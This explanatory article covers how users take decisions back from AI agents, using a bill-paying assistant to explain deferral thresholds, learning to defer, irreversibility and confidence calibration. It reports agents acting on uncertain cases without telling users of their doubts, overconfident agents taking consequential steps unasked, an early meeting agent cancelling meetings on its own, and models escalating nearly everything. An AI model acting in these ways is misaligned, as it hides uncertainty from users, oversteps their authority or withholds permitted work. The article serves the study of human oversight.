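# How users can take decisions back from AI systems when uncertainty is high

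## Handing a decision to an AI system and taking it back

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending a message, moving money or changing a file, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for and takes instructions from. In the simplest case, the principal is the user.

An agent can return a decision to a person, or a person can step in without prompting from the agent. Deferral means that the agent leaves the decision to a person instead of acting. An escalation is a deferral that sends a particular case to a named person or reviewer. A person who steps in can override the agent or withdraw its authority. An override stops, changes or reverses one decision. A withdrawal of authority, or revocation, ends the agent's permission to decide or act, either entirely or for one kind of action. The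 user can keep these powers or share them with a designated third party, such as a relative or colleague.

An assistant might pay a household's bills by reading the user's email, matching invoices to accounts and sending payments from the bank. Suppose each question to the user costs 2 pounds' worth of their time, and each wrong payment costs 50 pounds, counting the lost money and the afternoon on the phone to the bank. The user might as well pay the bills by hand if the assistant asks about everything, but an assistant that never asks will eventually make a wrong payment. The two costs determine how sure the assistant should be before it pays without asking.

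### What the user hands over

A user who delegates a decision can separately hand over the task, the permissions and the power to make the final decision. A household, for example, may give an AI assistant only the task of reading invoices and listing what is due. It may also permit the assistant to access the bank account and prepare a payment. The final decision is the assistant's only if it can send the payment without the user's approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise argues that delegation is more than dividing up work, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and so makes somebody accountable for the result.

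Users hand over some discretion whether or not they mean to. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people delegate in short, loosely worded instructions. The agent then has to choose how to carry them out. An instruction to "pay the bills", for example, leaves open the order, the day and the account.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working scale of autonomy for coding agents on a scientific computing platform. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent makes changes and runs commands, but must get the user's confirmation before changing anything outside their project directories or submitting a computing job. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The default is "approve", and the developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot".

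An agent's ability need not determine its place on such a scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, and an assistant able to run a company's accounts may still be allowed only to list what is due. Permissions can also be limited by amount and time. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), an owner lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two fixed times, after which the permission expires without anyone having to revoke it.

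### Four kinds of uncertainty

An agent may be unsure of the facts, what the user wants, its own competence, or whether it has authority to act, and these kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies.

If an assistant needs to know whether the electricity company has already taken this month's direct debit, it should check the bank statement before asking the user, who may not remember. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,022 steps from a benchmark in which agents handle requests to a shop and an airline. The missing information was in the world, meaning records, policies and the like, in 89.1% of the steps, and with the user in 10.9%. The user's share would probably be higher at home, because most households don't have a database to consult as a shop does.

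"Pay the builder" raises a different difficulty. If the builder has asked for a deposit of 80 pounds and quoted 240 for the whole job, no record shows which sum the user meant. To tell such cases apart, Li and colleagues have a model propose several readings of the request and predict the next action under each. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and one bit when two are equally likely. The total then splits exactly:

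H(a) = I(a; G) + H(a | G)

Here a is the next action and G is the reading of the request. The term I(a; G) measures how much the readings disagree about what to do, and H(a | G) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reading is fixed. In the builder example, one reading leads to paying 80 pounds and the other to paying 240, so the whole bit of uncertainty is in I(a; G) and the assistant should ask the user. If the user clearly wants the 240 pounds paid but the builder has two bank accounts on file, the whole bit is in H(a | G) and the assistant should check the records. When both terms are high, the system asks first, because the answer may determine which fact to check. It outperformed earlier methods while taking about two fewer steps per task, but its average success rate with a small model was still only 28.17%.

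Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, makes a related distinction with fewer resources by prompting the model for two scores, one for its confidence in the action and one for how incomplete the request is. On a simulated-household benchmark in which half the tasks lacked a necessary detail, using both scores instead of a single confidence score improved F1 for deciding when to ask for clarification by 73%, averaged over five models. F1 penalises both missed and needless questions.

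Sometimes an agent has the facts it needs and knows what the user wants, but still cannot do the task reliably. For example, a user might ask an assistant to split a heating bill among four flatmates by the days each was at home, when the assistant often gets such calculations wrong. Searching for more information or asking what the user wants will not help, so someone else should do the calculation. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) lists such capability limits separately from knowledge gaps and ambiguous queries.

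Authority is different because an assistant can be certain about everything else and still lack it. Suppose the landlord writes to ask for a further 200 pounds of deposit. The request is genuine and the sum is correct, but the user only told the assistant to pay the regular bills. Under the protocol in *MobileGrail* (2026), a work on the safety of phone agents, the instruction "do what Ella tells you" does not by itself authorise a new transfer to Ella's account. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is slightly more permissive about bookkeeping. It allows an agent that replies to an email to mark it as read, but requires explicit authorisation for every change to a calendar.

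An AI agent that is unsure what the user wants may also be unsure whether it has the authority to act. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, cite a 1958 statement of American agency law under which an agent who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. Under their own standard, an AI agent may act only if each assumption behind the act meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it holds, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent has told the user about it while the act can still be undone.

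A payment can also fall within every limit and still be the wrong one. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects that developers use the word "verified" both for an action that follows the rules and for one that does what the user wanted. Software can check that an action follows the rules before it happens and confirm this afterwards. But according to the paper, software can only estimate whether the action does what the user wanted, because nobody can observe the user's intention. This slightly overstates the problem, since users can say afterwards that a payment was wrong, although the money has left the account by then.

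### Where the person comes in

A person can approve each of an AI system's actions beforehand, watch it work and interrupt if needed, or review the results afterwards. For example, an assistant that pays a household's bills might show the user each payment and wait for approval. It might instead work through a list of payments while the user watches and can stop it, or make all of the month's payments and leave the user to check the statement.

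Reviewing an agent's action afterwards gives users little protection if the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable loss or effort. Such review also relies on the agent to report its doubts. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 agents an action they could undo, in tasks where search results had indicated a second matching record. Twelve agents went ahead in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs where they went ahead.

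Users change how they oversee AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to the news site The Decoder, new users let about 20% of sessions run without manual approval, and the share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

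The point at which a person enters a decision process shows little about how much they can change the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies human-in-the-loop systems by how much influence the person has. It uses the "oracle machine" from computability theory, a program that pauses at certain points to consult an outside source, and treats the human as that source. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different results.

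- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The human can let the machine finish or stop it.
- In an endpoint action there is one, at the end, and the human's answer is the output.
- In an involved interaction there are several, with no fixed limit, and human and machine take turns.

Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a route planner. The first offers the driver one route to accept or reject, the second offers several to choose from, and the third works through the journey with the driver from the start. By this test, a user who can only approve or reject each payment is doing no more than trivial monitoring.

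In March 2018, an Uber test car that had been driving itself for 19 minutes struck and killed a pedestrian. The human operator could have braked or taken the wheel at any time, but was looking down, and the first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the law requires meaningful oversight, since each real query also reveals something about what the machine is doing. They accept that it makes blame harder to assign and that long exchanges tire people. It also costs money, and at 2 pounds a question, a long discussion of a 15-pound water bill defeats its purpose. Their model gives the human an emergency symbol that halts the machine at once with no output. This power matters most to a user who wants authority back, so calling it "trivial" understates its value.

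### Early systems

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, sets out twelve principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. Horvitz built several of them into LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook mail program. LookOut estimated from each message the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was in a middle range, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment when it was high. If it could not identify the day, it showed the whole week. Horvitz listed asking users about their intentions and letting them easily stop the software as separate principles.

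LookOut served one person at a desk, and if that person ignored its question, the question disappeared. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) addresses a setting in which colleagues are waiting for the answer. A system with adjustable autonomy varies its own autonomy and transfers control of a decision to somebody else in key situations. Earlier rules transferred control when uncertainty was high, when a mistake could do serious harm, when the agent lacked the ability, or when the expected benefit favoured a transfer.

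The Electric Elves were software agents that arranged meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version waited indefinitely for its user to respond while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

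The replacement planned a sequence of actions in advance, such as asking the user, then delaying the meeting to gain time, and only then deciding. It chose the sequence by weighing the expected quality of each party's decision against the harm of waiting. Users still wanted a say, so the researchers added constraints that let them forbid or require particular actions, regardless of the calculation.

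### Why deferral and withdrawal are separate safeguards

Suppose a fraudster sends the household a copy of the plumber's real invoice with a different account number. The assistant finds the job in the calendar and a matching amount in an earlier email, and estimates a 99% chance that the payment is correct, so it does not ask the household to confirm. Even a rule for deferring that works as designed will not prevent this mistake, because the system is confident in its wrong answer.

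Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an agent's lookups would all return the same results in two situations, the agent acts without asking equally often in both. They also tested this with requests such as cancelling the flight of a passenger whose name matched two reservations. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted when the search listed both reservations or gave a count of two. When the search returned only the first reservation, with no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues regard that last condition as a test of the search tool more than of the agent. That is fair, but the passenger may lose the flight whichever is at fault.

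Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 accounts of AI agent failures from Reddit posts. In 4.2% of them, the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 3.6% it expressed more certainty than was justified. The agent asked needless questions in 1.2%. These shares don't show how often agents fail, because people choose what to post. In a follow-up survey, however, 13 of the 17 people who considered overconfidence had experienced it themselves.

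The user's power to take back a decision has to work without the assistant's agreement. A user who spots a fraudulent payment should not have to persuade the assistant first, and a user who has changed their mind does not need a better estimate than the assistant's. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists two such powers for the people who oversee high-risk systems: to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The assistant still needs to defer uncertain decisions to the user, because users don't watch their accounts all the time.

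This kind of independence depends on where the control is located. In PegasusAI Studio, the agent must ask before it writes to its own configuration, because doing so could change its permissions. For the household, the safest place for the control is the bank, which can refuse a payment the assistant sends after the user has revoked permission. The bank can do this whether or not the assistant is disposed to accept correction, which researchers call corrigibility.

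## How uncertain is too uncertain to act alone

Before each payment, a bill-paying assistant can compare the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that the payment is right. If the assistant pays without asking, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. A mistake costs the user 50 pounds, so acting costs (1 − p) × 50 pounds on average. Asking costs 2 pounds' worth of the user's time, assuming for now that the user answers at once and is always right. Acting is no dearer than asking when

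(1 − p) × 50 ≤ 2

which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. For any labour cost of asking and any error cost, the rule is:

act only if p ≥ 1 − (labour cost / error cost)

The deferral threshold is the probability of being right below which the system should ask the user. It equals 1 − (cost of a question ÷ cost of a mistake). Suppose a wrong payment costs £50 and a question costs £2, which puts the threshold at 0.96. If the assistant has a 0.99 probability of being right, paying without asking costs 50p on average, so a question would waste £1.50. At 0.90, paying without asking costs £5 on average, so a question saves £3. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 0.75, and if a mistake costs less than a question, the assistant should never ask.

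*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves two theorems about this rule. The first concerns an agent whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that 90% of the payments it rates at 0.9 turn out right. The threshold above is the only one that minimises this agent's expected cost, because the two costs are equal only at that value. This uniqueness also requires some cases to fall near the threshold. A household whose bills all score either 0.80 or 0.99 would do equally well with a threshold of 0.90.

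By the second theorem, a constant bias in the confidence estimate raises expected cost, and a larger bias raises it further. Suppose the assistant overestimates p by 0.05. It starts paying alone when its estimate reaches 0.96, but the true probability is then only 0.91, and each such payment costs 4.50 pounds on average, compared with 2 pounds for a question. If it underestimates p by 0.05, its estimate never exceeds 0.95, so it asks about every bill. A needless question wastes at most 2 pounds per bill, but the loss from overconfidence grows with the cost of a mistake.

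### From the reject option to learning to defer

The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the best recognition system by assigning weights to errors, correct readings and rejections, where the machine does not name the character. If an error has a weight of 1 and a rejection has a weight of c, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. The bill payer's threshold is the same rule with c = 2/50.

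The rule doesn't require an exact probability. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with c = 0.2, the system only has to determine that its probability exceeds 0.8, whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. But an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold does matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. For example, an assistant that is overconfident only about tradesmen's invoices could use a higher threshold for those and keep 0.96 for the electricity bill.

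*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, distinguishes two reasons to reject a case. In an ambiguous case, the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, as when one plumber sends two invoices for the same amount. A novel case, such as a household's first letter from a foreign tax office, is unlike anything in the training data. Novel cases are harder for a threshold rule because the model's estimate of p is an extrapolation. One design in the survey therefore filters out novel cases before the model makes a prediction.

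Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, no matter how well the person who takes over decides. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this constant with the loss that the decision-maker would incur in each case, and called the method learning to defer. They proved that Chow's rule is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is constant.

Suppose the user wrongly approves or rejects a payment with probability e, and that either mistake costs 50 pounds. A question now costs 2 + 50e, so the assistant should act when (1 − p) × 50 ≤ 2 + 50e, or

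p ≥ 1 − e − (labour cost / error cost)

With e = 0.05, the correct threshold for acting alone is 0.91, because a question costs 4.50 once we count the user's own errors. The overconfident assistant also acted from 0.91, but that was a mistake in its case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, without a labour cost, the system should defer when its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also argue for training the model to take the expert into account. In their illustration, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone probably fits neither group, but one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

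The user's error rate e can differ from case to case. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should then decide for itself despite its uncertainty. In the extreme case, a user approves whatever the assistant proposes and so has the same error rate as the assistant, 1 − p. Each question then costs 2 pounds without correcting any errors.

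### Accuracy and the right to decide

The formula compares only how often each party is right and has no term for whose money is at stake. It implies that a worse reviewer should get fewer questions, so if the assistant followed the formula alone, a user who grew tired or forgetful would gradually lose decisions to it.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) separates the quality of an answer from the authority to act on it. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on the economics of AI agents, similarly defines delegation as an account holder's right to give a machine limited, revocable authority. The mathematical model in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps the agent's beliefs separate from a record of what the user has authorised, and only a verified consent or revocation can change that record. On this view, a reviewer's error rate may lower the threshold for decisions the user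 has already delegated, but it cannot add to those decisions.

How readily a system should defer also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. Madras and colleagues suggest that a model should defer less often to a doctor on cases from a group that the doctor's decisions are biased against. That is reasonable when a patient would suffer from the doctor's mistakes, but much less so when the user would be making a mistake with their own money.

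If a reviewer is poor, users can also look for a better one. Learning to defer treats the decision-maker as fixed, but a household could send difficult invoices to a bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper errs in 1% of cases and also costs 2 pounds a question, the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.95, so the assistant should ask more often.

### Delay, irreversibility and the value of waiting

Users do not answer at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) includes separate costs for interrupting a person, for the answer and for each period of delay. If the person is available in any period with probability a, the expected wait is 1/a periods, so a user who is available on half of all days takes two days to answer on average. If a late bill costs 1 pound a day, this delay raises the cost of each question to 4 pounds and lowers the threshold from 0.96 to 0.92.

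When waiting could cause harm, an assistant has more reason to act without asking the user. A fraudster can exploit this by writing "pay today". The assistant should therefore judge the harm of waiting by a due date it can check, and ignore any urgency in the message.

The downside of asking a question also depends on what other work is waiting. When several agents share one person, answering one holds up the others. In an example from the same model, two stalled tasks carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period of delay, and the person is available half of the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. An agent with other work may also be right to ask earlier, since it can do that work while it waits.

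Irreversibility enters the rule through the error cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by what it takes to undo them:

- Some actions change nothing, such as reading a bank statement.
- Some have an exact inverse, such as scheduling a payment that the user can still cancel.
- Some allow only compensation, such as paying a supplier who refunds the money less a fee.
- Some have no remedy, such as a transfer to a fraudster who has emptied the account.

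Only different tools, not a better model, can make an action easier to undo once an AI system has taken it. For example, a bank could hold new payments for a day. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible step can rule out later corrections, so an estimate of the harm from a mistake should include everything that follows from it.

Users seem to care about irreversibility too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that high stakes alone did not make participants want to confirm an action. Whether the action was irreversible or visible to other people seemed to matter more, but the tasks differed in too many ways to show which of the two was responsible.

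When an action is irreversible, waiting can be better than either acting or asking. Suppose a builder's invoice shows a new account number, and the assistant is 90% sure it is genuine. Paying now costs 5 pounds on average, and asking the user costs 2. The builder's office can confirm the number tomorrow, and paying a day late costs 50 pence, so waiting is cheapest. If the bank could recall a wrong payment for 3 pounds, paying now would cost only 30 pence on average, which is less than the cost of waiting.

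Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open quasi-option value. *Metis AI* (2026) traces the idea to a 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher, and argues that standard expected-value calculations give it too little weight because they treat a decision as final. But the builder example suggests that the calculation goes wrong only when the choice is limited to paying or asking, with no option to wait.

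*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the general form of this rule to every possible question. For each one, the agent estimates how much better its final choice would be, on average, if it had the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the user the question with the highest result, but only if that result is positive. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however much uncertainty it removes.

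Dong and colleagues tested this on a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10. When questions carried a small penalty, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. The comparison is a little unfair, since no single threshold suits both stakes. A threshold calculated from the stakes of each decision would have been different for animals and diagnoses.

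### Thresholds that rise with severity

With a labour cost of 2 pounds, the threshold is 0.96 for a mistake that costs 50 pounds, 0.996 for one that costs 500 and 0.9996 for one that costs 5,000. Armesto and Kolb make this kind of increase part of the definition of a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without further approval. An action belongs to the envelope if it meets four conditions: it is what the user asked for, it rests on acceptable evidence, it follows a permitted procedure, and the agent has the authority to take it. Because an agent often cannot be certain of these, the probabilistic version requires

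Pr(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. The cost rule supplies one possible α, namely 1 − (labour cost / R), with the error cost as the measure of severity.

One example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Within these limits, it can place a hold on a fare and draft a notification. It asks about an increase close to $200 and needs approval before changing an international itinerary.

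The joint condition is strict enough that if the four conditions are independent and each has a 99% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 96%, which barely meets the bill payer's threshold. The formula also treats authority as an uncertain fact, so an agent could act despite a 4% chance that it has no permission. A household would do better to have software check authority as a yes-or-no test and use probabilities only for the rest. The definition doesn't specify how wide the boundary is, and Armesto and Kolb offer the framework as a proposal, without experiments.

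Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that as the consequences of a mistake become more serious, the best decision can move from acting to checking first, and then to abstaining when even checking isn't worthwhile. In their example, an agent has a 60-day-old shipping address. It should send printed documents there without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable.

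The same thing happens with an old account number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the number is wrong, not paying costs 10 pounds, and a check costs 1 pound and is right nine times in ten. By their formula, the assistant should pay without checking if a mistake costs less than about 31 pounds, check first if it costs between 31 and 720 pounds, and not pay if it costs more. Above 720 pounds, the check is no longer worthwhile because a reassuring result still leaves a 1.2% chance that the number is wrong. If the check were perfect, checking first would remain the best choice however far the cost of a mistake rose.

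Severity can also determine which safeguard to use. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an action's chance of failure by the harm it would do, then chooses among safeguards that suit the action, such as a trial run for a reversible change or human approval for an irreversible one. In a simulation, 7.02% of task runs using this method had a harmful side effect, compared with 14.75% when the system ranked actions by uncertainty alone with the same amount of computing, and 15.53% when it could only verify actions, whether or not they were reversible. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well each safeguard works, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the rules than for the percentages.

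### Where the rule breaks down

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their model assumes known, fixed costs. If a user estimates that a wrong payment would cost between 20 and 200 pounds, their threshold is between 0.90 and 0.99. If the two figures are equally likely, the average is 110 pounds and the threshold is about 0.98. This averaging assumes that the size of the loss is unrelated to the assistant's confidence. Fraud breaks that assumption because a good forgery looks right and costs a lot. *Proactive Service Agents* notes more generally that a fixed probability threshold may not be best when other features of the action also vary.

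Researchers can measure the value of a missing fact exactly only in artificial settings. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures it by the regret that could result from not knowing the fact. This works because the paper's benchmark turns every decision into an optimisation problem with a computable answer, a form that household decisions rarely take.

If the assistant could also send a 50,000-pound house deposit, the basic threshold would be 0.99996, and nobody could confirm that the assistant meets it. *ThinkJev* (2026), a paper on calibrated decisions by language models, reports that its statistical test needs about 300 error-free groups of decisions to certify an error rate of 1%. In proportion, certifying the 0.004% error rate that this threshold allows would take about 75,000 groups. A household that pays 20 bills a month would need more than 300 years to collect that many.

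The version with a fallible reviewer does worse. As the error cost grows, the labour cost stops mattering and the threshold approaches 1 − e, where e is the user's error rate. If the user errs 5% of the time, then under the formula an assistant that is 96% sure should send the deposit without asking, however large it is. The formula gives this answer because it assumes that somebody must decide now and that doing nothing is not an option. *Metis AI* argues that optimisation is the wrong approach when a loss is unbounded and unrecoverable. A household can avoid the problem by setting a payment limit at the bank, which caps the loss.

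Small errors can add up even when each decision follows the rule. An assistant that pays 20 bills a month at 97% confidence has a 46% chance of making at least one mistake, if the errors are independent. The expected loss is 30 pounds a month, which is still less than the 40 pounds it would cost to ask about every bill. So the rule works as long as losses simply add.

Checking each action separately fails when the user cannot afford the combined loss. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. A jump in a supplier's prices led many of them to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. A shared budget, charged before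 each purchase, kept the total within the limit for every number of agents tested. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler warn that a shared budget can still fail if the charges underestimate the extent to which losses occur together.

Zhang and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, adding a cumulative budget raised the share of harmful runs from 7.02% to 11.82%, because the budget ran out and the system then scrutinized low-risk actions late in the task. The two results are compatible, because a budget is useful when there is a real limit on what the user can lose. Without such a limit, it can divert scrutiny from the riskiest actions.

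Errors can also make later errors more likely. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that accumulated harm is more than a count of small failures, because earlier actions change later decisions. For example, after one payment to a fraudster, the account number is in the household's payment history. The next invoice then looks like a regular bill, so the assistant becomes more confident when it should be less confident.

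Finally, there are some decisions that a user would not delegate on any terms. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow the cost of an action to be a list of separate quantities, such as money, lost data and legal exposure, when no common unit fits them all. This avoids a false conversion between them, but it no longer gives a single threshold for acting alone. In moral dilemmas, p itself loses its meaning, since there may be no correct answer for the system to be right about. A user may want to approve every message to an estranged brother, however confident the assistant is and however minor a mistake would be. The assistant can treat that instruction as a limit on its authority without requiring the user to put a number on it.

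## Whether an AI system's confidence can be trusted

The threshold rule needs p, the probability that the assistant is right about a payment. Language models don't supply this number automatically, so developers have to extract it.

One source of confidence scores is the probability that a language model computes for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences score low whether or not they are right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this by having the model write several possible next steps, label them with letters and choose a letter. They used the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that step.

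Many commercial providers don't release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this works with any model, although the figure may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Developers can also ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If 17 of 20 answers are "pay 240 pounds", the confidence in that answer is 0.85. Ren and colleagues tried this with 20 varied prompts. It took 20 times as much computing, and in some cases the right option never came up, so the confidence in that option was zero.

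### Measuring calibration

Checking whether a system's confidence is calibrated requires a record of how often it was right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved geometry problems that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and state a probability for each. They excluded 13 that had already been solved or were badly worded. The model solved 9 of the other 87.

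| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 0.513. This is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and results. A perfectly calibrated system would score zero. The error depends somewhat on where the bands begin and end. The Brier score avoids bands by averaging (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A payment rated 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than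 the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 0.5 every time.

The model's confidence figures were still useful for ranking problems. If we pick one solved and one unsolved problem at random, there is a 71% chance that the solved one had the higher figure (an AUROC of 0.71), compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 0.75 or above, and 7% of the rest.

Developers with enough past outcomes can fix poor calibration by replacing each stated confidence with how often the system was right at that confidence, so 0.825 in the table becomes 0.375. This method doesn't fix poor ranking. An assistant that rates every bill at 0.97 and is right on 97% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help users find the forged invoice because every bill has the same score.

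Paying bills is much easier than research mathematics. The model also chose its own problems, and choosing those with the highest estimates tends to select overestimates, so the gap between its estimates and its results would probably be smaller on an ordinary set of tasks.

### Eight models and recorded human decisions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose cost rule sets the deferral threshold, also tested how eight models, two each from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families, decide when to escalate. The cases came from records of real human decisions: whether guests kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. As a check, they also gave the models a separate set of moral dilemmas, which the models escalated at least 68% of the time.

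Each case took two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction based on the case and a hint, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, it saw its prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to plot how often each model escalated at each level.

They fitted a line to these points and took each model's implicit threshold to be the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate most cases even if the hint were always right. Size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model had a higher threshold than the smaller one (81% against 56%), but GPT-5-mini had a much lower one than the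 smaller GPT-5-nano (53% against 91%). The models had not yet been told how serious a mistake would be, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself.

To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and measured how often the model escalated. They took its estimate to be the hinted accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. This estimate exceeded the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on toxic comments. The method is indirect, since a model might escalate less without a hint only because the prompt doesn't mention the possibility of error.

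The researchers next told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating, so the models should escalate when their accuracy is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of decisions that had the lowest expected penalty, given the accuracy in the hint.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
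| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help the Qwen model because it made better predictions but also escalated less often. When the prompt also included the costs, the model could reason about them.

Finally, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeds 1. The model then chose correctly in essentially 100% of cases, including those about films, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it chose correctly in about 84% of cases. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

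Even 84% makes the model look better than it is. When a mistake costs 20 or 50 times as much as a question, any figure in that range leads to escalation, which is usually correct. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters, only 48 to 68% of decisions were correct. So the model had learned to apply the cost rule, but there is little sign that it had learned how accurate it was. If it were used to pay bills with a threshold of 0.96, it would ask about every bill.

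### Newer models

These eight models are old by the standards of late 2026, and results from later tests are more mixed. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been at a particular place could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing and stating 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

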